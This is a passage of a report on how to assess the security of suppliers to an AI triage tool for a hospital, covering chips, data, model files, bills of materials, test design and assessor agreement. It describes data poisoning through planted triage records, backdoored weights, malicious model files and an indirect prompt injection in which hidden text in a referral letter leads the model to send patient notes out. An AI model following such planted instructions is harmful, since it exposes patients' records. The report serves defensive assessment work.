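Legal duties are harder to compare. Lawyers can usually agree on whether a statute requires companies to report software flaws to the state, but they may disagree about whether the country's courts would stop an abusive order. A consistent test would also have to cover friendly countries. In November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about an American data access law, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*. If any duty to give data to a state made a supplier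 high-risk, American cloud providers could fail the test too. So the test would need to distinguish a court order for particular records from an open-ended duty to assist intelligence agencies.

Governments can respond to some findings by requiring disclosure instead of imposing a ban. An earlier draft of the EU's security label for cloud services would have required non-EU providers to form joint ventures with European companies. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* describes a later version under which they would only have to provide information, including where they store data. Disclosure lets a hospital decide how much foreign control to accept, but it helps little if every suitable provider is foreign.

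The Anthropic dispute shows why ownership criteria are incomplete even when assessors can test them. The department was concerned that the company itself could restrict or change its model, not that a foreign state controlled the company. A hospital could ask every supplier whether it can do the same, and require the hospital's approval before any update takes effect. An integrator that runs a fixed copy of an open-weight model could meet that requirement, whatever the model's country of origin. A company that rents out its model could promise to meet it, but the hospital would still need evidence that it had done so.

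## What would be checked at each kind of supplier

Under any of the four positions, what an assessor should check depends on what the supplier does. *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, recommends that independent assessments cover the controls that belong to each supplier's role. For the triage tool, an assessor would check mostly different things at the cloud provider's data centre and at the company that sells old triage records.

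### Infrastructure suppliers

The cloud provider's machines handle patient notes in readable form because AI models generally need unencrypted data, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. An outside intruder might see the notes, and so might another customer on the same hardware if the provider fails to keep customers apart. A technician could tamper with a chip on site, or someone could have altered it at the factory.

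*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier might resist very strong attackers. The preliminary draft, from March 2026, was written by a non-profit task force that wants leading AI companies to be able to protect their models from the most capable state hackers by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A hospital has no use for many of the draft's measures, such as windowless rooms that block radio signals. But the draft also specifies how an AI accelerator, a chip designed to run AI models, should protect data from the computer in which the chip is installed, and how a buyer could check that it does.

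The most basic protection is for firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Firmware operates the chip's other defences, so an attacker who replaces it can switch them off. An accelerator should therefore accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and should check the signature with a key fixed in the hardware. An assessor can test this by trying to load a slightly altered copy of the signed firmware. The chip should reject it even if the assessor has full control of the host, the computer in which the chip is installed.

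The accelerator should also stop the host from reading its memory. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on a secure area of the host's main processor, so it falls short of what Thiergart and colleagues want.

Customers also need protection from each other. CoSAI warns about caches, where providers store earlier answers to save time, because a badly designed cache could show one hospital's data to another. An assessor could open two test accounts, enter an invented patient with an unusual name in one, and try to extract the name from the other. Hundreds of failed attempts would be reassuring but would not rule out subtler leaks, such as one visible only in response times.

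Physical access is easier to examine. The assessor can compare the data centre's entry log with its work orders and ask why someone went in at 3 a.m. when no repair was due. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a standard to stop state hackers, which would require interlocking doors and at least two authorised people in the most sensitive areas. However, they would let a company's own security officer certify the building, and they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

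The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) recommends more modest measures that suit the hospital's provider better: signed firmware, verified start-up, logs, and a separate network for administrators with its own log-ins.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets an accelerator chip prove to a distant computer what firmware it is running. When the chip starts, it calculates and stores a fingerprint of its firmware. Before the triage tool sends any patient notes, it sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the number and the fingerprint, signed with a secret key that the host cannot read. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. The tool sends the notes only if the signature is valid under the manufacturer's public key and the fingerprint is on a list of approved firmware.

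This is unusually good evidence because, unlike a report from the cloud provider's own collector, it does not depend on the provider's honesty. The chip's key comes from the chip's manufacturer. The tool can also repeat the check before every connection.

The evidence is narrow, though. A fingerprint identifies the firmware but does not show that it is free of flaws. Commercial chip makers also do not design against physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker who altered the chip at the factory could install a backdoor beneath all its other defences, and the chip might still give correct replies.

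Approved software can also leak data when its operations are combined. An attacker who controls the host might run small, individually authorised operations in an order that copies patient notes out of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current products have no defence against it. The firmware could check the order of operations, or the provider could allow only larger programs that someone has verified as a whole.

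### Checks before and after buying chips

Under the SL5 draft, an organisation tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them. It checks that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation gives valid replies, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. The value of a clean result depends on the sample size and the kind of fault. These tests would catch a batch that left the factory with a protection switched off. A chip with a hidden backdoor would probably pass, because its visible features all work.

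The draft therefore adds physical inspection, including X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These checks may expose a counterfeit, but no available test can show that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing extra.

Thiergart and colleagues also want continuous reviews of every supplier against the same criteria. The US federal control they build on covers foreign ownership and the supplier's ability to assess its own suppliers, so one review can combine technical checks with questions about who controls the company. At the cloud provider, an assessor would ask for the list of suppliers, choose an important one, such as a chip maker, and read the provider's latest review of it. If that review is a questionnaire that nobody followed up, the provider has documented the control but mostly hasn't put it into practice.

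The task force does not know whether accelerators that meet all its hardware requirements will be available in time. A law could reasonably require signed firmware and isolation tests now, but requiring the full set would be premature.

### Data suppliers

Besides being tampered with, the data company's triage records could leak, carry the wrong labels, or come from a hospital that never agreed to sell them.

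An assessor could check origin and rights by picking 20 records and asking the company to trace each one to the hospital that created it and the agreement that permits its use. CoSAI recommends a manifest that lists each source, its version, and the processing steps applied to the data. A dataset of web links is harder to check, because the owner of a linked page can change it after the assessment.

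A hash, the same kind of fingerprint used for model weights, shows whether the dataset changed between the data company and the integrator. ASD's ACSC warns that a hash verifies data only against the source and misses changes made before publication. If an employee poisons the records before the company calculates the hash, the integrator's copy will still match.

Access logs help cover that gap. The company should limit who can change records and log every change somewhere that those people cannot edit. The assessor can alter a dummy record and check whether the log records it. But the assessor cannot tell from a log whether an authorised change was honest.

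Many data companies pay contractors to label records, which here means deciding how urgent each case was. CoSAI notes that human reviewers can introduce errors by accident or on purpose. To catch these errors, the company can have a second person label some records without seeing the first answer, and mix in cases that doctors have already ranked. An assessor would ask for each labeller's error rate and for examples of what the company did about labellers with high error rates. Agreement between labellers is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because two people following the same faulty instructions can agree on the wrong label.

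These checks don't cover what happens to the data later. Developers often give trusted sources more weight in training. CoSAI gives the example of a mix with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider at the model company could raise the forums' share to 25% without changing any records, and every hash would still match. The model company has to protect and log these settings itself.

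### Why a clean sample does not prove a clean dataset

Data poisoning means changing training data to make the resulting model misbehave. The model may become less accurate overall, or it may fail only on inputs with a particular feature. ASD's ACSC cites joint reporting by security agencies that attackers already do this, but gives no figures on how often.

Suppose an attacker planted 200 of the data company's 400,000 records. Each planted record describes chest pain, mentions the same clinic, and has a low priority. An assessor who reads 1,000 records at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none of them (0.9995^1000).

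A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the planted records can look ordinary. Some patients with chest pain have strained a muscle and can safely wait, so a doctor who read one of the 200 records might agree with its label. The harm comes from the pattern across the records, which teaches the model that chest pain at this clinic is never urgent. An assessor who compared the clinics might notice the difference, but the attacker could have used a drug name, a turn of phrase or a combination of symptoms instead of the clinic.

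Automated detection has not solved this either. Thiergart and colleagues concluded in 2026 that reliable detection remains an open research problem and that the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and having people review anything the software flags. They also propose recording which detector version screened each dataset, so that the company can rescan it when detectors improve. An assessor can easily check that record.

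ASD's ACSC also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. If all 200 planted records fell into one part, the model trained on it might rank that clinic's patients differently than the other models do. But if the attacker spread the records evenly, every model could learn the same fault. The comparison would also miss the fault if none of the test notes mentioned the clinic.

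Assessors should therefore limit what they claim. They can establish that a data company controls who changes its records and investigates suspicious ones, but not that the dataset is clean.

### Software and model suppliers

The TanStack attack showed that a malicious package can reach users through a project's real release process. An attacker can also hide code in a model file or change the weights so that the model misbehaves only in certain cases.

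Suppose the triage tool rents the large language model that ranks patients, and also contains a small open-weight model, downloaded as a file, that finds similar past cases. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold instructions as well as weights, so opening the file may run an attacker's code on the integrator's computer before anyone has used the model. According to ASD's ACSC, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites without security checks catching them.

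Safer formats store the weights without instructions to run. ASD's ACSC finds that they rarely have significant disadvantages, which makes them a good candidate for a legal requirement. An assessor can list the model files on the integrator's machines, check their formats, and test whether a harmless file containing a forbidden instruction will open. Attackers can still hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to reassemble. Light retraining can break up such malware, but it often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

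A supplier should also sign its software and models. The Open Source Security Foundation's summary *Advancing Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Model Signing v1.0, a specification developers can use to sign model files. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announces a model-signing guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI recommends checking signatures after training, before deployment and while the model is running. The assessor can change one byte of a test model and see whether the system refuses to load it.

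The same protection should cover the copies of a model that a developer saves during a long training run. An insider could replace a saved copy and then force the run to restart from it. CoSAI also recommends that two people review changes to the code that defines a model, and that the developer keep tamper-proof records of its tests. Without such records, someone could use fraudulent results to get a bad model approved.

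The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records, so an assessor has to examine the process that produced the record as well as the record itself. One test that would have exposed TanStack's weakness is to propose a harmless code change from an outside account and see whether it can place a file anywhere the release process will later read.

The assessor can check how a supplier handles vulnerabilities by picking several flaws announced in the past year and following each from first report to repair. The model company should also have a way to receive reports about its models, for example that a certain request makes one reveal private data. It may not be able to patch a model as quickly as code, but it can warn customers and restrict the feature involved. None of these checks can rule out a hidden trigger in the model's weights.

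### How to read an AI bill of materials

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cyber agencies from the G7 countries, has published a list of the minimum information an AI system's bill of materials should contain. Its seven groups cover the bill itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 13 May 2026). None of it is mandatory, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported.

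The AI fields are in addition to those for ordinary software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers the ordinary software fields. CISA, the US cyber agency, published it with partners in July and intends it to replace an older list from another US agency.

A short, invented bill for the triage tool might contain these entries.

| Entry | What the hospital can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
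|---|---|---|
| Written by the integrator after the build, dated 1 December 2026, and signed | The integrator vouches for this list | The list is complete |
| Screen package, version 3.4.1 | Whether a newly announced flaw in that version affects the tool | The package is free of unknown flaws |
| Case-matching model, version 1.2, with a hash | Its own copy is the one on the list | The model behaves well |
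| Rented language model, version unknown | The tool depends on a model that the integrator cannot fully identify | Which version ranked yesterday's patients |
| 400,000 triage records from the data company, with a licence for AI training | Whom to ask about the records | The labels are right, or the data company had the right to grant the licence |

In an incident like the one on 11 May 2026, the hospital could search its bills of materials for the malicious package versions within minutes, instead of writing to the integrator and waiting for a reply.

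The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group distinguishes the author of a bill from the producer of a component. Here the integrator is the author, but it did not make the rented model or collect the records, so it may have copied what other companies told it about them. The bill should also state when in the development process the author generated it, because a bill generated before the build may leave out something that the build added.

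If a producer does not give a version, the author should mark it as "unknown" rather than leave it blank, so that the hospital can refuse to sign the contract until the integrator gets an answer. The hospital can use a hash to check the case-matching model but not the rented model, because it has no copy of the rented one.

Many real bills would contain less than this one. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of more than 2.9 million public models on the model-sharing site. For the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, they used an open-source tool to generate a bill from each model's public page. The required fields were always complete, but those on limitations, safety risks and other AI-specific matters were often weak or missing.

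The result is less contradictory than it sounds because the required fields mostly identify the model and the bill, so a tool can fill them in without information about how the model was trained. Erfan and colleagues measured whether information was present, not whether it was true, so the bills may be less reliable than their scores suggest. However, a developer may know much more than it publishes, and a paying customer could demand the rest.

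A law that only requires "a bill of materials" could therefore produce thousands of valid files that leave out what a hospital needs to know. The law should name the AI fields that matter and make suppliers explain each field marked "unknown". Suppliers could also use the tools Erfan and colleagues describe, which write and sign the bill during training. Such a bill would record what the training system used instead of what someone remembered later, though a compromised system could still sign a false one.

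### Integration suppliers

The integrator connects the tool to the hospital's patient records, so its mistakes can expose those records even if every other supplier has done its job well. The integrator may give the tool's account more rights than the tool needs, leave a password in its code, or keep its own access after the project ends. An assessor can test for each of these directly.

| Control | What the assessor does | What the test can miss |
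|---|---|---|
| Limited privileges | Uses the tool's account to open records from a department it does not serve | Rights that a later update adds |
| Protected secrets | Searches code and logs for passwords, and tries old passwords that the integrator says it replaced | A copy on someone's laptop |
| Limited tool permissions | Asks the model to change a record that it should only read | A permission nobody listed |
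| Separate test and live systems | Tries to reach live records from a test machine | Real records that someone copied into the test system by hand |
| Clean handover | Tries the integrator's accounts after the project ends | A hidden account |

A tool permission lets a model act on another system, for example to search records or send a message. CoSAI recommends read-only access where possible. The integrator has to enforce this limit outside the model, for example by giving it an account that cannot change records. An instruction never to change records is not enough, because a cleverly worded note may lead the model to change them anyway.

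Secrets such as passwords deserve attention because a single stolen one can give an attacker wide access. An integrator can limit the damage by using passwords that expire within minutes and giving staff access only while they need it. Separation also matters, as TanStack's shared cache shows.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much the tool can do without a person. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a system only provides information, as the triage tool does when it suggests a priority. The hospital then needs ordinary logs and a list of permissions. If the tool could update records after a nurse approved each change, CoSAI would also require a test every three months to confirm that staff can override it. For systems that act on their own in most cases, CoSAI requires a test of the off switch monthly or after each deployment.

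At handover, when the hospital takes over daily responsibility for the tool, the integrator should provide the bill of materials, a list of every account, instructions for stopping the tool, and a contact for each component. The assessor can stage a false alarm to see whether the hospital's staff can stop the tool, reach the right supplier and keep treating patients. Different staff may be on duty during a real attack, so a successful exercise does not guarantee that the response will go as well.

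### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the model company, the maker of the records system and the maker of the hospital's messaging system have all passed their assessments. The integrator connects their products so that the tool can read referral letters, look up patients and reply to outside doctors.

An attacker sends a referral letter with a hidden sentence, in white text on a white background, that says to find every patient with a certain illness and send their notes to an outside address. A nurse asks the tool to summarise the letter. The model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. The records system returns the notes because the tool's account has permission to search for them, and the messaging system delivers them as it would any other message.

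The records and messaging systems worked as their makers intended, and the model company may have disclosed that its model sometimes follows such instructions. The danger came from combining the systems with the model, much as a composition attack on a chip combines operations that are harmless separately.

CoSAI discusses a similar attack on a customer-service chatbot and divides responsibility among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for barriers that limit the damage, and the application developer for checking inputs and restricting access to data. The organisation that uses the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot may access and for responding to incidents. This division should reduce disputes after an attack, but someone still has to test the assembled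 tool beforehand.

An assessor could put harmless versions of the letter into a test copy of the tool, with invented patients, and watch for outgoing messages. Even if 50 letters fail to trick the model, a differently worded one might succeed. CoSAI also suggests recording during testing which system functions the software normally uses, so that an unexpected network connection in live use raises an alarm.

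Limiting what the tool can do would be safer. The integrator could let it open only the record of the patient named on the referral, as confirmed by the nurse, and require staff to approve every outgoing message. The assessor could then check the permissions directly instead of predicting how the model would react to every possible letter. The tool would need reassessment if it were connected to a new system, even one with its own certificate.

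### Who can prove each control

CoSAI sensibly recommends exactly one accountable party for each component, so that suppliers cannot all blame each other. But its summary of evidence names two parties for three of the framework's five layers. Its example list of minimum evidence covers model companies, cloud providers and two other kinds of vendor, but not data companies. ASD's ACSC is more helpful on data companies because it gives buyers questions to ask about the source of training data and how the supplier prevents tampering.

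An organisation may also be accountable for a control without being able to prove that it works. CoSAI makes the organisation that uses an AI system accountable for managing who can log in, but assigns much of the practical work to the platform provider, which may hold the only complete logs. A hospital in that position needs a contractual right to see those logs. ASD's ACSC recommends agreeing on audit rights and shared responsibilities in contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* advise customers to check that suppliers' attestations meet the customers' own objectives.

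The following table applies the CoSAI and Australian guidance to the triage tool. It lists the party best placed to produce the evidence, which is not always the party that should be held accountable for a failure.

| Control | Party able to prove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Cloud provider | A failed attempt to load an altered copy |
| Isolation between customers | Cloud provider | Results of attempted break-ins |
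| Physical access | Cloud provider | Entry logs and a site visit |
| Remote attestation | Chip maker, through the key in the chip | A signed reply that the tool can check |
| Chip checks and supplier reviews | Cloud provider | Sample results and recent reviews |
| Data origin and rights | Data company | Traced records and agreements |
| Data hashes and access logs | Data company | Matching hashes and a test change in the log |
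| Labelling quality | Data company | Repeat labels and error rates |
| Screening for poisoned records | Data company | Screening records, with detector versions |
| Training settings | Model company | Protected records of the data mix |
| Signed models and provenance | Model company | Signatures and a test of the release process |
| Vulnerability handling | Maker of each component | Past flaws, from report to repair |
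| Safe file formats | Integrator | A list of model files and a refused test file |
| Bill of materials | Integrator, using its suppliers' data | A signed bill for the current version |
| Privileges and tool permissions | Hospital, with the integrator's help | Refused requests from the tool's account |
| Secrets and separate test systems | Integrator | A search for passwords and a blocked connection |
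| Handover | Hospital | Closed accounts and a practice incident |
| Safety of the assembled tool | Integrator | Tests with planted instructions |

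## Writing controls that two assessors would judge alike

Suppose a law states that "the supplier shall protect model integrity", which means preventing anyone from altering a model without permission. One assessor finds a page on model integrity in the integrator's security policy and passes the integrator. Another changes one byte of a model file, finds that the triage tool still loads it, and fails the integrator. Neither has misread the law, because it doesn't specify what to check.

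If assessment is compulsory, the integrator can look for an assessor who only reads policies, and a supplier that loses a contract can fairly complain that another assessor would have passed it. Under self-assessment, government lawyers would struggle to prove that a supplier knowingly lied about a duty with two plausible meanings.

### Six parts of a test

To turn the duty into a test, its author must specify the scope, precondition, procedure, expected result, pass rule and record. The example below covers the small case-matching model that the integrator downloads as a file, and the loader, the program that reads this file into memory. It excludes the rented language model because the integrator has no copy of it.

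| Part | Wording for the triage tool | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every machine that loads the case-matching model, including backups | An assessor tests only the main server |
| Precondition | The machine has its live settings, and a correctly signed model loads | A broken loader that refuses every file passes |
| Procedure | Offer the loader an altered file, an unsigned file and a file signed with a revoked key | Assessors try different files |
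| Expected result | The loader refuses each file before using any of it, and logs the refusal | The loader shows a warning and then loads the file |
| Pass rule | The loader refuses and logs all three files on every machine tested | Assessors disagree about two refusals out of three |
| Record | File hashes, machine names, software versions, times and log entries | Nobody can repeat the test or settle an appeal |

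The assessor makes the altered file by changing one byte of a correctly signed model and leaving the signature alone. The signature no longer matches the contents, so the loader should refuse the file. The unsigned file tests for a different mistake. A loader may check a signature if it finds one but accept a file that has none, which would let an attacker bypass the check by deleting the signature.

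A revoked key is one that its owner has withdrawn, often because someone may have stolen it. A signature made with such a key is still mathematically correct, so the loader will refuse the file only if it checks a current list of revoked keys. To test this, the integrator creates a spare key and signs a model with it. The assessor confirms that the model loads, asks the integrator to revoke the key, and tries to load the model again.

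Even this small test needs a lot of detail. If the loader downloads the list of revoked keys once a day, an assessor who tries again after five minutes may see the model load, while one who waits until the next morning will see a refusal. The control therefore needs a time limit for refusing the model, such as one hour after revocation. It must also state what the loader should do when it cannot reach the list. A hospital might prefer to keep the tool running on yesterday's list during a network failure, but an assessor should not have to make that choice during the assessment.

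A loader that passes the test can still accept a model that someone poisoned before the integrator signed it. It may also accept an old version with a known flaw, because the old signature remains valid. The author could test for the second problem by adding a withdrawn version of the model to the test files.

The record has to identify the exact version tested. NCSC's *Vendor security assessment*, written for telecoms operators, says that customers cannot share evidence if a vendor makes a different version for each of them. Hospitals likewise could not share evidence about an integrator's loader if the integrator customised it for each hospital. The NCSC also tells operators not to rely on a vendor's documents alone, and recommends spot checks and evidence extracted from the product.

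### How NIST divides up a requirement

NIST, the US standards agency, has done much of this work for ordinary security. SP 800-171, the standard on which LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score, has 110 requirements. A companion document, SP 800-171A, divides them into 320 statements for assessors to check, according to *The Definitive NIST SP 800-171 Self Assessment Template*, a guide from the software vendor Etactics.

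Requirement 3.3.9, for example, limits who can manage a system's audit logs. A copy of the assessment text on Hugging Face gives two objectives. The supplier must have identified which administrators may manage the logs, and nobody else may do so. The assessor can examine documents and settings, interview the administrators, or test the system. A good test would be to log in as an administrator who is not on the list and try to switch off logging, since the result would hardly depend on the assessor's opinion.

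Other objectives add almost nothing to the requirement. Under requirement 3.13.16, suppliers must protect the confidentiality of stored CUI (controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret). According to the text on Hugging Face, the assessor must determine whether "the confidentiality of CUI at rest is protected". One assessor might accept an encrypted disk, while another might ask how many employees hold the key.

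Some objectives are easy to judge but let the supplier set the standard. Requirement 3.4.7 covers five things that a supplier should restrict if it doesn't need them: programs, functions, ports, protocols and services. For each, the assessor checks whether the supplier has defined which ones are essential, defined how it limits the rest, and enforced those limits, which makes 15 objectives in total. Two assessors would probably agree on most of them, but a supplier can avoid restricting any programs by defining them all as essential.

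The scoring rule also affects whether assessors agree. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, published in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, allows an assessor to mark a requirement as "met" only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective. Partial credit is rare. Suppose a supplier satisfies every objective, but an assessor wrongly rejects each one 2% of the time, independently of the others. A requirement with two objectives would wrongly fail 4% of the time, and one with 15 would do so 26% of the time (1 − 0.98^15). Dividing a requirement into smaller statements therefore improves agreement only if it makes each statement much easier to judge.

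Two assessors can also apply the same objectives with different thoroughness. NIST's *SP 800-171A* leaves the depth and coverage of an assessment to the customer, so a buyer that doesn't specify them may get a review of the administrator list or a test of every account. Both assessors must also use the same edition. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) replaced the 2018 objectives, but the CMMC rule still uses the old ones. eCFR lists Revision 2 of the requirements, and a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile specifies the June 2018 edition of SP 800-171A.

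CMMC's highest level comes closest to the model-integrity test. Suppliers must verify the integrity of "security critical and essential software" with cryptographic signatures or a root of trust (a component that a machine relies on to check everything else). The mechanism is clear, but the assessor still has to decide which software is essential, and the requirement does not specify what should happen when a check fails.

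### Clear and unclear provisions in EN 304 223

None of the NIST requirements was written with AI models in mind. The European standards body ETSI tried to fill that gap with *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, which it adopted in December 2025. ETSI (2026) describes 13 principles, each with several provisions, that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 provisions in an earlier version.

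Hall wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the standard would provide "clear, testable requirements". Hall works for DSIT, the UK department that developed the code of practice behind the standard. Some provisions fit that description much better than others.

| Provision | What an assessor can check | What two assessors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shall "release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they share | Whether each shared file matches a published hash | Which hash methods are strong enough |
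| Operators shall tell users before updating a model | Whether the notice came first | How much notice is enough |
| Developers shall "put proportionate protections in place" for confidential weights | Whether any protection exists | Whether it is proportionate |
| Developers and operators shall ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Whether particular attacks succeed | Which attacks to try, and how often |

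The provision on hashes is the clearest, but even it allows a developer to publish the hash on the same website as the model, where an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A better version would require the developer to sign the hash or publish it somewhere separate.

Listing the protections required for each level of harm could make "proportionate protections" testable. For a model trained on patient records, the list might allow only named employees to download the weights. The assessor would try to download them from an ordinary staff account. The list could omit an equally good protection, so the supplier should be able to propose an alternative and a test for it.

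"Withstand" is harder to fix. Nobody can try every attack, and ETSI itself warns that AI systems will remain riskier than usual even after suppliers apply controls. An assessor who took the word literally would fail every supplier, while one who read it loosely would pass any supplier that had tested its system against a few attacks. A workable version would list the kinds of attack, the number of trials, and the number of successful attacks allowed.

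ETSI EN 304 223 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to test every model and system they release but only recommends independent security testers, so a developer can comply without letting an outsider test anything.

### The status of TS 104 216

ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether an AI system meets EN 304 223. The standard refers readers to it for guidance but gives no publication date. In January 2026, an article by the trade association techUK, reprinted by Wired-Gov, described it as "currently in development". In July it was not on the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, but the page displays only four of the committee's documents, so this is weak evidence that it was still unpublished. Its publication remains unconfirmed. ETSI describes the document as guidance on evaluation and validation, which does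 not establish how it will define a test.

Publication might not make assessments consistent. ETSI lists TS 104 216 among references that "are not required for conformance", so two assessors could use different tests and both claim to have applied EN 304 223. A government that wants to put the standard into a law or contract has to specify the tests as well.

CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing a cybersecurity standard for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Their draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. According to the draft, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is adequate. The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoned data, manipulated inputs and leaks of confidential information, and on how much testers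 should assume an attacker knows.

That structure is more promising for repeatable tests than the one in EN 304 223. However, the clause on acceptance criteria fills less than a page, which leaves little room for a numerical limit for each attack. A supplier may also use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it documents its justification. This is sensible while the techniques are immature, but assessors must then judge the justification, and they may disagree.

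### How many items to test

A control should also specify how many items the assessor must test. Suppose a share p of a supplier's machines lack a required setting, and the assessor picks n machines at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being sound, so the probability that all of them are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty machine is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of the machines are faulty, an assessor needs to test 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one (1 − 0.95^59 = 0.951). Rarer faults need much larger samples.

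| Share of items with the fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the supplier has far more items than the assessor tests. If the integrator has only 40 build machines and two are faulty, a random sample of 31 is enough, so the assessor might as well test all 40 with a script.

It also assumes that the machines are chosen at random. An integrator that picks the machines can leave out the bad ones, and an assessor who picks whichever are easiest to reach may do so by accident. The assessor should draw the sample with a program and record the seed, the starting number from which the program generates its choices, so that a second assessor can reproduce the list.

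Two careful assessors can reach different verdicts even when both sample at random. Suppose a supplier passes only if a random sample of 59 machines contains no faulty ones, and 1% of a large supplier's machines are faulty. The supplier has about a 45% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^59). If two assessors draw separate samples, they will disagree about 49% of the time.

A larger sample with a small allowance for faults reduces this problem. If each assessor tests 181 machines and fails a supplier with five or more faults, a supplier with 5% faulty machines still has a 95% chance of failing. A supplier with 1% faulty machines now passes about 96% of the time, and two assessors would reach different verdicts on it only about 7% of the time. This requires three times as many tests. The supplier should still have to repair every fault the assessor finds, including those within the allowance.

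### What 300 failed attacks can show

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on a model. Suppose an assessor sends the triage tool 300 referral letters containing hidden instructions, and the tool follows none of those instructions. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^300 = 0.049). The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

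A 1% success rate might still be dangerous. An attacker who sent 200 such letters would have an 87% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^200). If one success would expose every patient's notes, the hospital needs to limit the tool's permissions as well as keep the success rate low.

The 300 trials also have to be independent. If the assessor writes 30 letters and makes ten slightly different copies of each, the tool may handle all ten the same way. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. The result applies only to the kinds of letter that the assessor sampled.

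### Measuring agreement

Before making a set of controls compulsory, a government could have two assessors apply them to the same supplier without seeing each other's findings. Suppose they judge 100 controls as follows.

| | Assessor B passes | Assessor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor A passes | 60 | 10 |
| Assessor A fails | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 controls, but they would agree on many even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. Each assessor passes 70% of the controls. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a control 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 58%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

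κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these assessors achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. The table may be more useful to suppliers. When one assessor fails a control, the other passes it a third of the time, so a supplier that fails a control has good reason to pay for a second assessment.

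With only 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, so a small trial cannot distinguish mediocre controls from fairly good ones. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every control passes. If both assessors pass the same 90 controls and each fails a different five, they agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. A regulator should therefore publish the whole table alongside kappa.

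Two assessors can agree on every control and still be wrong. If both only read policies, for example, they might miss the same unsigned model. To check accuracy, the trial organiser could plant known faults in a test system and count how many each assessor finds.

Disagreements between assessors show the control's author what to rewrite. It helps if both assessors first judge the same evidence. If they disagree on that evidence, the wording or the pass rule is probably unclear. If they agree on it but disagree after gathering their own, the procedure or the sample is the likelier cause.

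### Why AI tests are hard to repeat

The loader test should give the same result every time because a loader normally follows fixed rules. Tests of a language model's behaviour often give different results when repeated, even when the control is well written.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a hidden instruction works one time in ten, an assessor who tries the letter once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while one who tries it 30 times has a 96% chance of seeing it work at least once. The control therefore has to state the number of attempts and the highest acceptable rate of failure. Many models have a setting that removes most of this randomness by making them pick the most likely next word. But if the hospital runs the tool with the ordinary setting, an assessor who switched to this one would be testing a configuration the hospital doesn't use.

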